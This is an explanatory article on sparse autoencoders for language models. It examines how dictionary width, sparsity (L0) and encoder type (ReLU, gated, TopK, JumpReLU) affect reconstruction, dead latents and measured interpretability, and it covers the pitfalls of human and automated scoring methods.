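# How Dictionary Width, Sparsity and Encoder Type Affect the Share of Interpretable Latents in Sparse Autoencoders

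## Sparse autoencoders and the three settings under comparison

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers use to predict the next token. An SAE approximates this vector by adding a few directions from a long learned list called the dictionary.

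Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing, and some do. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports a direction in a dictionary for Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Other directions have no meaning that people can put into words. Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose the length of the dictionary, the number of directions active at once and the rule that selects them, and published SAEs differ on all three.

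### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Many neurons are hard to describe briefly, even though the single neuron is the obvious unit to examine in a neural network. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In a vision model, a single neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and neurons with one meaning monosemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, reports that monosemantic and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer.

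The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network gives features (properties of the input, such as "this is French") overlapping directions, and so represents many more of them than its activation vector has dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this can work because only a small subset of features is active on any given input, so most of the possible collisions between features don't happen at once.

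*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), illustrates this with two features that share a single dimension. Let the activation be $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each $f$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. A positive $h$ then indicates the first feature and a negative $h$ the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to zero, the same value as when neither is present. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of tokens, that happens on one token in 10,000.

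Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features on perpendicular directions produce mixed neurons if those directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. With or without superposition, the remedy is to look for directions instead of neurons. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) proposed this approach, with linear combinations of neuron activations as the units of analysis. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, many of the directions that researchers have since found are substantially more monosemantic than individual neurons. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis turned out to be false.

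### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a list of strengths, one for each entry in the dictionary:

$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f(x) = \sigma(\pi(x))$$

The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

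Here $x$ is the activation vector, with $n$ numbers, and $M$ is the number of dictionary entries, normally far larger than $n$. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $M$ rows and $n$ columns, so multiplying it by a vector gives one number per entry. Adding the learned offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ to these numbers gives the pre-activations $\pi(x)$. The function $\sigma$ sets some of them to zero, and the encoders under comparison differ mainly in this function. The result, $f(x)$, is a list of $M$ non-negative strengths. The vector $d_i$ is column $i$ of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ and gives the direction of entry $i$ in activation space. A second learned offset, $b_{\text{dec}}$, acts as a centre point, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Some SAEs, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet, don't subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ in the encoder. This makes no substantive difference because $b_{\text{enc}}$ can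 absorb the subtraction.

A latent is one entry of this dictionary, consisting of the direction $d_i$ and its strength $f_i(x)$ on each token. Many papers use the term "feature" instead, but Shi and colleagues prefer "latent" because it is still unclear whether a given entry matches a feature that the language model has.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a loss small on a large collection of activation vectors:

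$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, where $S$ measures how far the code is from sparse and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. In the original recipe $S$ is the L1 norm, $\lVert f(x) \rVert_1 = \sum_i f_i(x)$, which is the sum of the latents' strengths. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero between them and ordinary gradient-based training can't use it.

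An SAE can also lower the L1 penalty by shrinking all strengths and lengthening all directions to match, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Most SAEs prevent this by fixing each $d_i$ at length one. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each strength by the length of its direction inside the penalty.

### Width, L0, fidelity and dead latents

The dictionary width $M$ is the number of latents. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents.

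L0 is the average number of latents that are active, meaning their strength is above zero, on a token. A lower L0 means a sparser code. L0 was below 300 in all three Claude dictionaries, so even in the narrowest, fewer than 0.03% of the latents were active on an average token.

Reconstruction fidelity is how much of the original survives. The direct way to measure it is to compare the vectors, usually by dividing the reconstruction error by the error that comes from always guessing the average activation. The three Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance on this kind of measure. The other way is to put $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ while the language model runs and see how much worse it predicts the next token. A common version of this is the loss recovered:

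$$1 - \frac{CE(\hat{x}) - CE(x)}{CE(0) - CE(x)}$$

$CE$ is the model's average prediction error (cross-entropy) when it runs on the original activations, the reconstruction, or a vector of zeros. For one SAE on Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, the gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues lists a $CE$ of 2.54 with the original activations, 3.18 with the reconstruction and 16.15 with zeros, which gives a loss recovered of 95%.

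The figure overstates the SAE's quality, because replacing activations with zeros damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* about their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents and runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. It recovers 98.2% of the loss by this formula, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

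At a fixed width, lowering L0 reduces reconstruction accuracy. A sum of twenty directions can reach only some points in activation space. If a twenty-first direction is allowed, with its strength free to vary, the best available sum either moves closer to $x$ or stays where it was. Widening the dictionary reduces this loss of accuracy, since a larger dictionary is more likely to contain directions that fit a given vector well.

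*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on publicly released SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open research model. The table gives the results for one encoder type, TopK. Each cell shows the reconstruction error, multiplied by 100, and the share of latents that were active at least once on the test text.

| L0 | 4,096 latents | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
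|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.11 (99.8% active) | 2.63 (98.6%) | 2.35 (90.3%) |
| 80 | 1.91 (100.0%) | 1.59 (99.3%) | 1.41 (79.6%) |
| 320 | 0.54 (66.3%) | 0.52 (46.3%) | 0.51 (25.5%) |
| 640 | 0.15 (23.3%) | 0.15 (6.8%) | 0.16 (2.6%) |

The error falls steeply down each column as more latents become active. Across the rows, extra width cuts the error by about a quarter at an L0 of 20 but has no effect at 640. This fits a remark by Gao and colleagues that reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the dimension of the activation vector.

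Good fidelity at a low L0 does not guarantee a meaningful dictionary. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token, which could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything, by keeping a separate latent for every possible vector.

The percentages in the table refer to dead latents, which never or almost never activate on a large sample of text. All other latents are live. Papers use different cutoffs, so their shares are only roughly comparable. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both count a latent as dead if it stays off for 10 million tokens, whereas Yin and colleagues count it as live if it fires once on their evaluation set.

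Dead latents can make up most of a dictionary. In the Claude SAEs, their share rose from about 2% at 1 million latents to 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million, which leaves the largest with around 12 million live latents. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% die without precautions. They reduced this to 7% at 16 million latents by starting training with the encoder matrix as the transpose of the decoder matrix and adding a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Nominal width can therefore be misleading. In the bottom row of the table, the widths differ by a factor of sixteen, but the live latents number roughly 950, 1,100 and 1,700.

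### How the four encoders select latents

The oldest of the four encoders uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A latent is therefore on whenever its pre-activation is positive. ReLU alone doesn't make the code sparse, so training uses an L1 penalty to push most pre-activations below zero.

The penalty increases with the size of the strengths as well as the number of active latents, so training makes the strengths too small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this shrinkage in the gated paper with a single latent whose correct strength is 1 and a coefficient $\lambda$ of 1. If the SAE gives the latent strength $f$, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 1/2$, half the correct value, even though $f = 1$ would give a perfect reconstruction.

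The gated encoder is designed to remove this bias. For each latent, one calculation determines only whether it is on, and another estimates its strength if it is. The sparsity penalty applies only to the on/off calculation, so it no longer reduces the strengths. Because a hard on/off switch provides no gradient, training penalises the positive part of the value that the switch thresholds, and an additional loss term trains these positive parts to give a decent reconstruction on their own.

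TopK, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work on autoencoders, removes the sparsity penalty, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. The encoder instead keeps the $K$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 directly, whereas a ReLU encoder requires trial and error with $\lambda$ to reach a desired L0.

The JumpReLU encoder comes from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024). Each latent $i$ has its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. Pre-activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. The sparsity penalty is the number of active latents multiplied by a coefficient, $\lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$. The thresholds have no usable gradient, so training substitutes an approximate one whenever a pre-activation falls in a narrow window around its threshold. L0 still depends on $\lambda$, although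 the paper also gives a variant of the penalty that steers L0 towards a chosen target.

Suppose an SAE has only four latents, with pre-activations of 0.2, 0.9, 1.5 and 3.0 on some token. On a second token the third number drops to 0.8 and the others stay the same. The rules then give these strengths:

| Rule | First token: 0.2, 0.9, 1.5, 3.0 | Second token: 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.2, 0.9, 1.5, 3.0 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 3.0 |
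| ReLU, offsets lowered by 1 | 0, 0, 0.5, 2.0 | 0, 0, 0, 2.0 |
| TopK, $K = 2$ | 0, 0, 1.5, 3.0 | 0, 0.9, 0, 3.0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 0, 0, 1.5, 3.0 | 0, 0, 0, 3.0 |

On the first token, ReLU leaves all four latents on, while TopK and JumpReLU keep only the third and fourth, both at full strength. A ReLU encoder can also switch off the two weak latents if training lowers the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ by 1, but this reduces the other two latents by 1 as well. A ReLU latent's strength is measured from the same point at which it turns on, so the encoder cannot remove weak signals without understating strong ones.

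TopK and JumpReLU give different results on the second token. The second latent has a pre-activation of 0.9 on both tokens. Under TopK, it is off on the first token and on for the second only because another latent's pre-activation fell. Under JumpReLU, its state depends on its own pre-activation and threshold, and the number of active latents varies from token to token.

The gated encoder doesn't need its own row in the table if its two calculations share their weights, as they do in the version its designers recommend. Both calculations then measure the activation along the same direction, up to a positive scaling factor and an offset. Turning a latent on when the first result is positive is therefore equivalent to turning it on when the second exceeds some threshold, which is the JumpReLU rule. The two encoders are still trained differently, since the gated encoder uses an L1 penalty with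 an extra loss term and the JumpReLU encoder penalises the number of active latents.

Weak activations are also the main reason to suspect that the encoder affects interpretability, because a latent that activates weakly on many unrelated texts is hard to describe. Gao and colleagues list removing weak activations as one advantage of TopK.

Newer designs mostly build on these rules. BatchTopK selects latents over a whole batch of tokens, so $K$ is an average and individual tokens can use more or fewer latents. Matryoshka SAEs keep that selection and also require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

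### Separating the three settings

In principle, an experimenter can choose width, L0 and encoder type independently. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, pairs widths of 16,384 and 65,536 with an L0 of 80 or 160 for the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka encoders.

Changing one setting often changes another. With ReLU encoders, researchers cannot set L0 exactly. The ReLU SAEs that Yin and colleagues group under a nominal L0 of 640 have a measured L0 of 336 at 4,096 latents and 501 at 16,384, so comparing the two widths also means comparing two sparsity levels. The share of latents that are live also varies with the encoder. Among their Pythia SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of roughly 40 to 55, 99% of the latents were live with TopK, 73% with ReLU and 52% with JumpReLU. Two dictionaries of the same nominal width can therefore have very different numbers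 of latents to examine.

Researchers usually judge whether a latent is interpretable by reading the texts that activate it or by having a language model read them. The question is whether the share of randomly drawn latents judged interpretable depends on how wide the dictionary is, how many latents are active at once, and which encoder selects them.

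## What an interpretable-latent rate measures

The interpretable-latent rate is the share of randomly sampled latents that pass a stated test of interpretability. If 120 of 200 sampled latents pass, the rate is 60%. The rate depends on the SAE, but also on which latents the researchers sample, which test they use, and where they set the pass mark.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of SAEs trained on a protein model, shows how much these choices can matter. The study sampled 150 latents from the 20th to the 60th percentile of activation frequency and kept 141 after screening. The test was to pick out the one example among five that did not activate the latent, which a random guess gets right 20% of the time. The paper counts a latent as interpretable if at least half the answers are right. The released code has a looser rule, which requires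 only a result significantly above chance, and 61 of the 141 latents (43%) pass it. Every latent that meets the strict rule also meets the loose one, so the strict rate is at most 43%. The frequency band also mattered, since an earlier attempt used latents that activate more often and almost none of them were clearly interpretable.

### Rates and mean scores

Many papers report the average score of the sampled latents instead of a rate, but two dictionaries with the same average can have different rates. Suppose every latent in dictionary A scores 0.70, while half the latents in dictionary B score 0.95 and half score 0.45. Both dictionaries average 0.70, but if a latent must score at least 0.80 to count as interpretable, the rate is 0% for A and 50% for B.

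| | Mean score | Rate with a pass mark of 0.6 | Rate with a pass mark of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 0.70 | 100% | 0% |
| Dictionary B | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |

A and B have the same mean, but A has the higher rate at one pass mark and B at the other. B is the better choice for a researcher who wants many latents with a clear meaning, but the means don't show this.

Real scores can be as spread out as dictionary B's. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) had people take a similar odd-one-out test on 56 latents from SAEs for a small language model. Average accuracy was 65%, but a third of the latents scored above 80% and one in seven scored below 30%.

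A rate treats a near miss the same as a complete failure. If many latents score close to the pass mark, a slightly stricter judge can lower the rate a lot while barely changing the mean. In dictionary A, with a pass mark of 0.70, lowering every score by 0.01 would cut the rate from 100% to zero. It is therefore best to have the whole distribution of scores, or at least the rate at more than one pass mark.

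### Human ratings

The most direct way to test whether latents are interpretable is to ask people. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five raters each judge one latent from each of 81 SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, for a total of 405 ratings. The SAEs covered three encoders (gated, TopK and JumpReLU), three layers, three sites within each layer, and L0 values near 20, 75 and 150. Raters saw the latents in random order, without knowing which SAE each came from. For each latent, they read summary statistics and texts from the full range of activation strengths. They then answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the latent was mostly monosemantic, and wrote a short explanation if they had one.

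The natural choice is to count only "yes" answers as passes, and counting "maybe" as well would raise the rate. Human ratings have no chance level because there is no correct answer to guess, and a generous rater could find a theme in almost anything. Random order and blinding help, as does having every rater judge every SAE, since one rater's generosity then raises the rates of all three encoders alike. But these steps don't show how many "yes" answers a meaningless dictionary would get. Researchers could find out by mixing in latents from an SAE with random weights, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues used such a baseline only for their automated scores.

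### Simulation scores

People can rate a few hundred latents, but dictionaries have thousands or millions, so most studies use a language model as the judge. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed the oldest of these methods at OpenAI for single neurons, and others have since applied it to latents. It has three steps:

1. A language model reads texts along with the latent's activations on them and writes a short description of what activates it.
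2. A language model reads the description and some texts without their activations, and predicts how strongly the latent is active on each token.
3. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

If $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$, $s_t$ is the simulated one, and bars denote averages, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

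A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the latent, while unrelated predictions score 0 on average. A realistic baseline is above 0. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran the procedure on an SAE with random weights, the mean score was clearly positive, though much lower than for trained SAEs. The scale has no obvious threshold above which a latent counts as interpretable. They reported the distribution and mean of the scores for 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs.

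Studies differ in which texts they use. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard as mixing the texts with the strongest activations with randomly drawn ones. This favours strong activations, but it gives a steadier score from few texts, which is useful because simulating each text takes a lot of compute. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead used texts that activate the latent to different degrees. Their judge, Google's Gemini Flash, predicted activations on the same texts it had used to write the description, though without seeing the true values, so a description that fits only those texts would not lose points. Templeton and colleagues avoided this problem by having Claude 3 Opus predict activations that had not been used to write the description.

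### Detection scores

Detection replaces the token-by-token prediction with a yes-or-no question. The judge reads the description and a handful of short texts, and decides for each text whether the latent is active anywhere in it. The score is the share of correct answers. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes this as a formula. With $N$ test texts, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_n = y_n]$$

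where $y_n$ is 1 if the latent is active in text $n$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_n$ is the judge's answer, and the bracket counts 1 when the two agree. Detection is also much cheaper. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with the open model Llama 3.1 70B costs about $600 by detection and at least $3,600 by simulation.

The main tests used 100 texts that activate the latent and 100 that don't. The activating texts included ten from each decile of activation strength, so the test covers the whole range. Chance is 0.50. As a check, descriptions assigned to latents at random were also scored, and their median was 0.51. The latents' own descriptions had a median of 0.74.

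*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, uses a smaller and less balanced version of the test. Each latent gets only 14 texts: ten random ones, two with the strongest activations, and two drawn with probability proportional to activation strength. The judge is OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The benchmark averages the judge's accuracy over 1,000 live latents and sets no pass mark.

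Because ten of the 14 texts are random and will rarely activate the latent, a judge that always answers "no" scores about 10/14, or 71%. A description that fits only the two strongest texts can reach 12/14, or 86%. A score of 74% is therefore respectable in the test by Paulo and colleagues but barely better than a constant "no" in SAEBench. The research group EleutherAI avoided this problem in a 2024 version of detection, which had 50 activating and 20 other texts, by using balanced accuracy. This is the average of the accuracy on activating texts and the accuracy on the others, so a constant answer scores 50% whatever the mix.

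Fuzzing, a test similar to detection, marks certain words in each text and has the judge decide whether those words activate the latent. A latent can count as interpretable on one test but not the other. Paulo and colleagues report a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B whose description refers to verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge could recognise the right kind of verb once it was marked. It scored 0.43 on detection, because such verbs occur in nearly every text and the description doesn't specify which texts activate the latent.

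Intruder detection, Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, doesn't use a description of the latent. A person or language model reads four texts that activate the latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. The active words are highlighted in the four activating texts, and random words are highlighted in the intruder. All four activating texts come from the same activation decile, and the score is averaged over deciles. Random guessing would score 20%. Because the test uses no description, a latent can pass even if its meaning is hard to put into words, and a poorly written description can't make a good latent fail.

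All of these tests are based on the texts that activate a latent, but some latents are easier to understand from their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words associated with reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6.

### Strong activations and the whole range

Strong activations are usually easier to interpret than weak ones. In Paulo and Belrose's test, people found the intruder 78% of the time when the texts came from the strongest deciles, compared with 65% overall. A study that samples only top activations therefore tends to report a higher rate than one that samples the whole range, even for the same dictionary.

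The choice of activations also matters when the judge writes the description. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that is active on "buffer" and similar words. The judge described it as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things when it saw only the top activations. It wrote a broader description when it saw examples from the whole range, one that also covered zones, cushions, film buffs and the television character Buffy. The broad description scored 0.93 on detection and the narrow one 0.74. The narrow description would have scored well on a test made up of top activations alone.

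Sampling the whole range can also produce a worse description. Another latent is active on descriptions of food and leftovers. Given the top activations, the judge identified this, and its description scored 0.89. Given texts from the whole range, it wrote something vague about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, close to chance. With a pass mark of 0.8, the same latent would pass or fail depending on which texts the judge was given. Over several hundred latents, however, descriptions based on the whole range scored higher on average.

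### Specificity and sensitivity

Suppose that a description of a latent reads "mentions of dogs". It could be wrong in two ways: the latent may be active on texts that don't mention dogs, or it may stay off on texts that do. Specificity measures the first and sensitivity the second:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{text fits the description} \mid \text{latent is active})$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{latent is active} \mid \text{text fits the description})$$

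Some papers use the terms recall and precision. EleutherAI treats the description as a classifier that predicts whether the latent is active, so the description's recall equals the latent's specificity, and its precision equals the latent's sensitivity. In EleutherAI's example, a latent is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad. It has perfect recall because it covers every activating text, but it also covers many texts on which the latent is off, which lowers its precision. The description "stop after don't" is too narrow. It has perfect precision but lower recall, because it misses the activating texts with "won't".

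Templeton and colleagues measured specificity directly. Claude 3 Opus compared a latent's description with roughly 1,000 of its activations, strong and weak, and rated each on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the text. |
| 1 | It is related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the active words. |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the active words, or related to the text near them. |
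| 3 | It cleanly identifies the active words. |

A high share of 3s counts as success. The rubric has no chance level, so Templeton and colleagues also applied it to randomly chosen neurons and found them significantly less specific than randomly chosen latents. They looked more closely at four latents with straightforward meanings, including a Golden Gate Bridge latent. Ratings were high for strong activations and fell as the activations weakened. The bridge latent also activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

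Every text in this procedure activates the latent, so the ratings don't show whether the latent fails to activate on texts where it should. Suppose 1,000 texts in a collection mention dogs, and a latent is active on 200 of them and on no other texts. Every activating text fits the description "mentions of dogs", so specificity is 100% and all the ratings can be 3, even though sensitivity is only 20%.

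Detection scores include texts on which the latent is off, but a random draw of these rarely includes any that match the explanation. In the example, 999,800 texts don't activate the latent, and 800 of them mention dogs. A random draw of 100 contains an average of 0.08 texts that mention dogs, so more than nine in ten tests would include none. With the ten random texts in SAEBench, the average is 0.008. The latent would get a nearly perfect score. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing the inactive texts from those that activate similar latents, which would make the test harder.

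Measuring sensitivity requires texts that fit the description, whether or not they activate the latent. Templeton and colleagues write that they had difficulty measuring it rigorously because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. They made only a basic check that the Golden Gate Bridge latent is strongly active on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.

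Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, introduced a way to measure sensitivity for thousands of latents. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 texts that activate a latent, without any description of the latent, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The sensitivity score is the share of new texts that activate the latent. They applied this method to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents. Among the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Poorly generated texts did not cause these low scores. Human raters compared 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latent with texts that did activate it, and judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable, compared with 83% for real activating texts.

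About 6% of the latents with excellent scores are inactive on at least half of the texts that should activate them. This share is small, but it matters for some uses. For example, a latent for harmful requests that activates on only some of them would be a poor detector, even if its meaning looks clear in the texts that do activate it.

### Dead latents and the denominator

A dead latent has no activating texts, so it cannot pass any of these tests. Counting dead latents as failures, rather than excluding them from the sample, can lower the rate a lot. In Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents are dead. If, hypothetically, 70% of the live latents in each dictionary passed some test, the rate would be 70% for all three with dead latents excluded, but about 69%, 46% and 25% with them counted as failures.

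| | 1M dictionary | 4M dictionary | 34M dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All latents | 1.05 million | 4.19 million | 33.6 million |
| Live latents | 1.03 million | 2.73 million | 11.7 million |
| Rate over live latents (assumed) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Rate over all latents | 68.6% | 45.5% | 24.5% |
| Number of interpretable latents | 0.72 million | 1.91 million | 8.22 million |

On the same assumption, widening the dictionary leaves the rate over live latents flat, cuts the rate over all latents by almost two thirds, and raises the number of interpretable latents elevenfold. Whether width appears to help, hurt or make no difference therefore depends on the measure. The rate over live latents is the chance that someone who comes across an active latent will be able to understand it. The rate over all latents measures how much of the dictionary's capacity went to something understandable, and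 the count is the number of readable parts into which the model's activity has been split.

The number of dead latents in a dictionary also depends on the texts used to count them. Paulo and colleagues ran a 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, and about 15% of the latents never activated. The share fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, and it was 1% on a collection closer to the SAE's training data.

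Most automated tests also exclude latents that are live but rarely activate, because the tests need a minimum number of activating texts. This affects wide dictionaries more. On the same web text, about 30% of the latents in the 131,000-latent SAE activated no more than 200 times, compared with roughly 10% in a 16,000-latent SAE. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which uses the SAEBench procedure, sets aside each latent's strongest activations and discards the latent if none remain. It collected more than 100 candidates per group so that 100 would be left after these discards.

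Tian and colleagues scored only latents that activated on at least 15 texts in 2 million tokens and stayed active on at least 90% of those texts after they were cut to short snippets. This excluded 51% of latents in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million. In the SAE with the 1,347 high scorers, they drew 10,000 latents and kept 2,061, so the high scorers are 65% of the latents kept but only 13% of those drawn. Many of the excluded latents may also be interpretable, since nobody tested them. But because the filters remove a larger share of the wider dictionary, the latents left in it are a more select group, and the two dictionaries' rates describe different kinds of latents.

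### Sampling error

Even with a perfect test, a rate from a sample is only an estimate. If $n$ latents give a rate of $p$, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The JumpReLU paper has 405 human ratings, 135 for each encoder. If the rate for one encoder is near 60%, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/135}$, or about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 68%.

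The difference between two encoders' rates is less certain than either rate, because both rates contribute error. With 135 ratings per encoder, the margin of error for the difference is about 12 points, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times the margin for a single rate. If raters approved 60% of the latents from one encoder and 68% from another, the gap could easily be due to chance. Each encoder has only 45 ratings at each of the three sparsity levels, so the margin for a difference between two of these smaller groups is about 20 points.

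| Latents per group | Margin for one rate near 60% | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 135 | 8 points | 12 points |
| 200 | 7 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 4 points |

Human studies of this size can therefore rule out large differences between encoders, but not differences of five or ten points. Reducing the margin of error for a difference to five points would take about 740 ratings per group. Automated tests can easily produce that many ratings, and SAEBench's 1,000 latents per SAE would keep the error in a rate small.

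The formula leaves out some sources of error. It treats the ratings as independent, although those in the JumpReLU paper came from only five people and 27 SAEs per encoder type. If each width is represented by a single SAE, sampling more latents makes the rate for that SAE more precise but doesn't show how much retraining would change it. Each latent's score is also uncertain, because people in Paulo and Belrose's study saw only about 10 to 20 sets of texts per latent. For a latent with a true accuracy of 60%, ten sets give a standard error of 15 points, so its measured score could be above or below most pass marks.

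### Conditions for a fair comparison

Researchers can attribute a difference in rates to width only if they hold the encoder, L0, training tokens, layer, language model, judge and treatment of dead latents fixed. When they compare encoders or sparsity levels, they also have to hold width fixed. Few comparisons control for all of these factors.

L0 is hard to match exactly. Templeton and colleagues used the same sparsity coefficient for all three Claude dictionaries, which doesn't guarantee the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for six L0 values between 20 and 640 for every encoder and width, but the encoders trained with a sparsity penalty sometimes missed the target. To show how scores change with width, they averaged over all SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. They warn against using these averages to compare encoders, because some encoders had more SAEs at the sparse end of that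 range.

Training is easier to match, and the SAEs in SAEBench were all trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Narrow and wide dictionaries still aren't fully comparable, because the wider ones use more computation on the same data and may contain rarer latents. A latent that is active on one token in 10 million would be active only 50 times in such a run. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of training steps for their largest dictionary separately, to get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, so it differs from the smaller ones in training as well as width.

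Scores also depend on where in the model the SAE is trained. Paulo and colleagues found lower scores in the earliest layers than in later ones, and slightly higher scores for SAEs trained on the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) than for those trained on the output of a single component.

The choice of judge can affect the rate more than any property of the dictionary, so rates from different judges should not be compared. On the 56 latents for which people had an average accuracy of 65%, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 27%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new training method for SAEs, reports that its judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with human annotators on 97.3% of answers. It also rescores all the SAEs with GPT-5 to see whether the results depend on the judge.

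## Measured interpretability from thousands to millions of latents

Several studies have compared the interpretability of dictionaries of different widths, up to about a million latents, under similar conditions. They report average scores rather than the share of latents that are interpretable. Early results on small dictionaries showed no clear trend, but SAEBench, a much larger comparison from 2025, found that wider dictionaries generally score higher. Anthropic and OpenAI described far larger dictionaries in 2024, with up to 34 million latents, but neither company's paper gives interpretability scores for random latents at each size.

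### Early results on small dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the first papers to apply SAEs to language models, compared average automated interpretability scores across dictionary sizes. The dictionaries were small, and some had fewer latents than the activation vector has dimensions. Scores were similar at every size, but the larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, so they explained more of the model's activity with latents that were no harder to understand.

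In 2024, Gao and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They trained TopK dictionaries of different widths and L0 values on one layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and computed an automated explanation score for 400 randomly chosen latents from each. Because TopK fixes L0, they could vary width without changing sparsity. The researchers found no clear trends in the scores, though the scores partly distinguished the dictionaries with so many active latents that individual latents were active on a large share of tokens.

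A sample of 400 may have been too small to reveal a modest effect. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two dictionaries is

$$1.96 \times 0.2 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{400}} \approx 0.028$$

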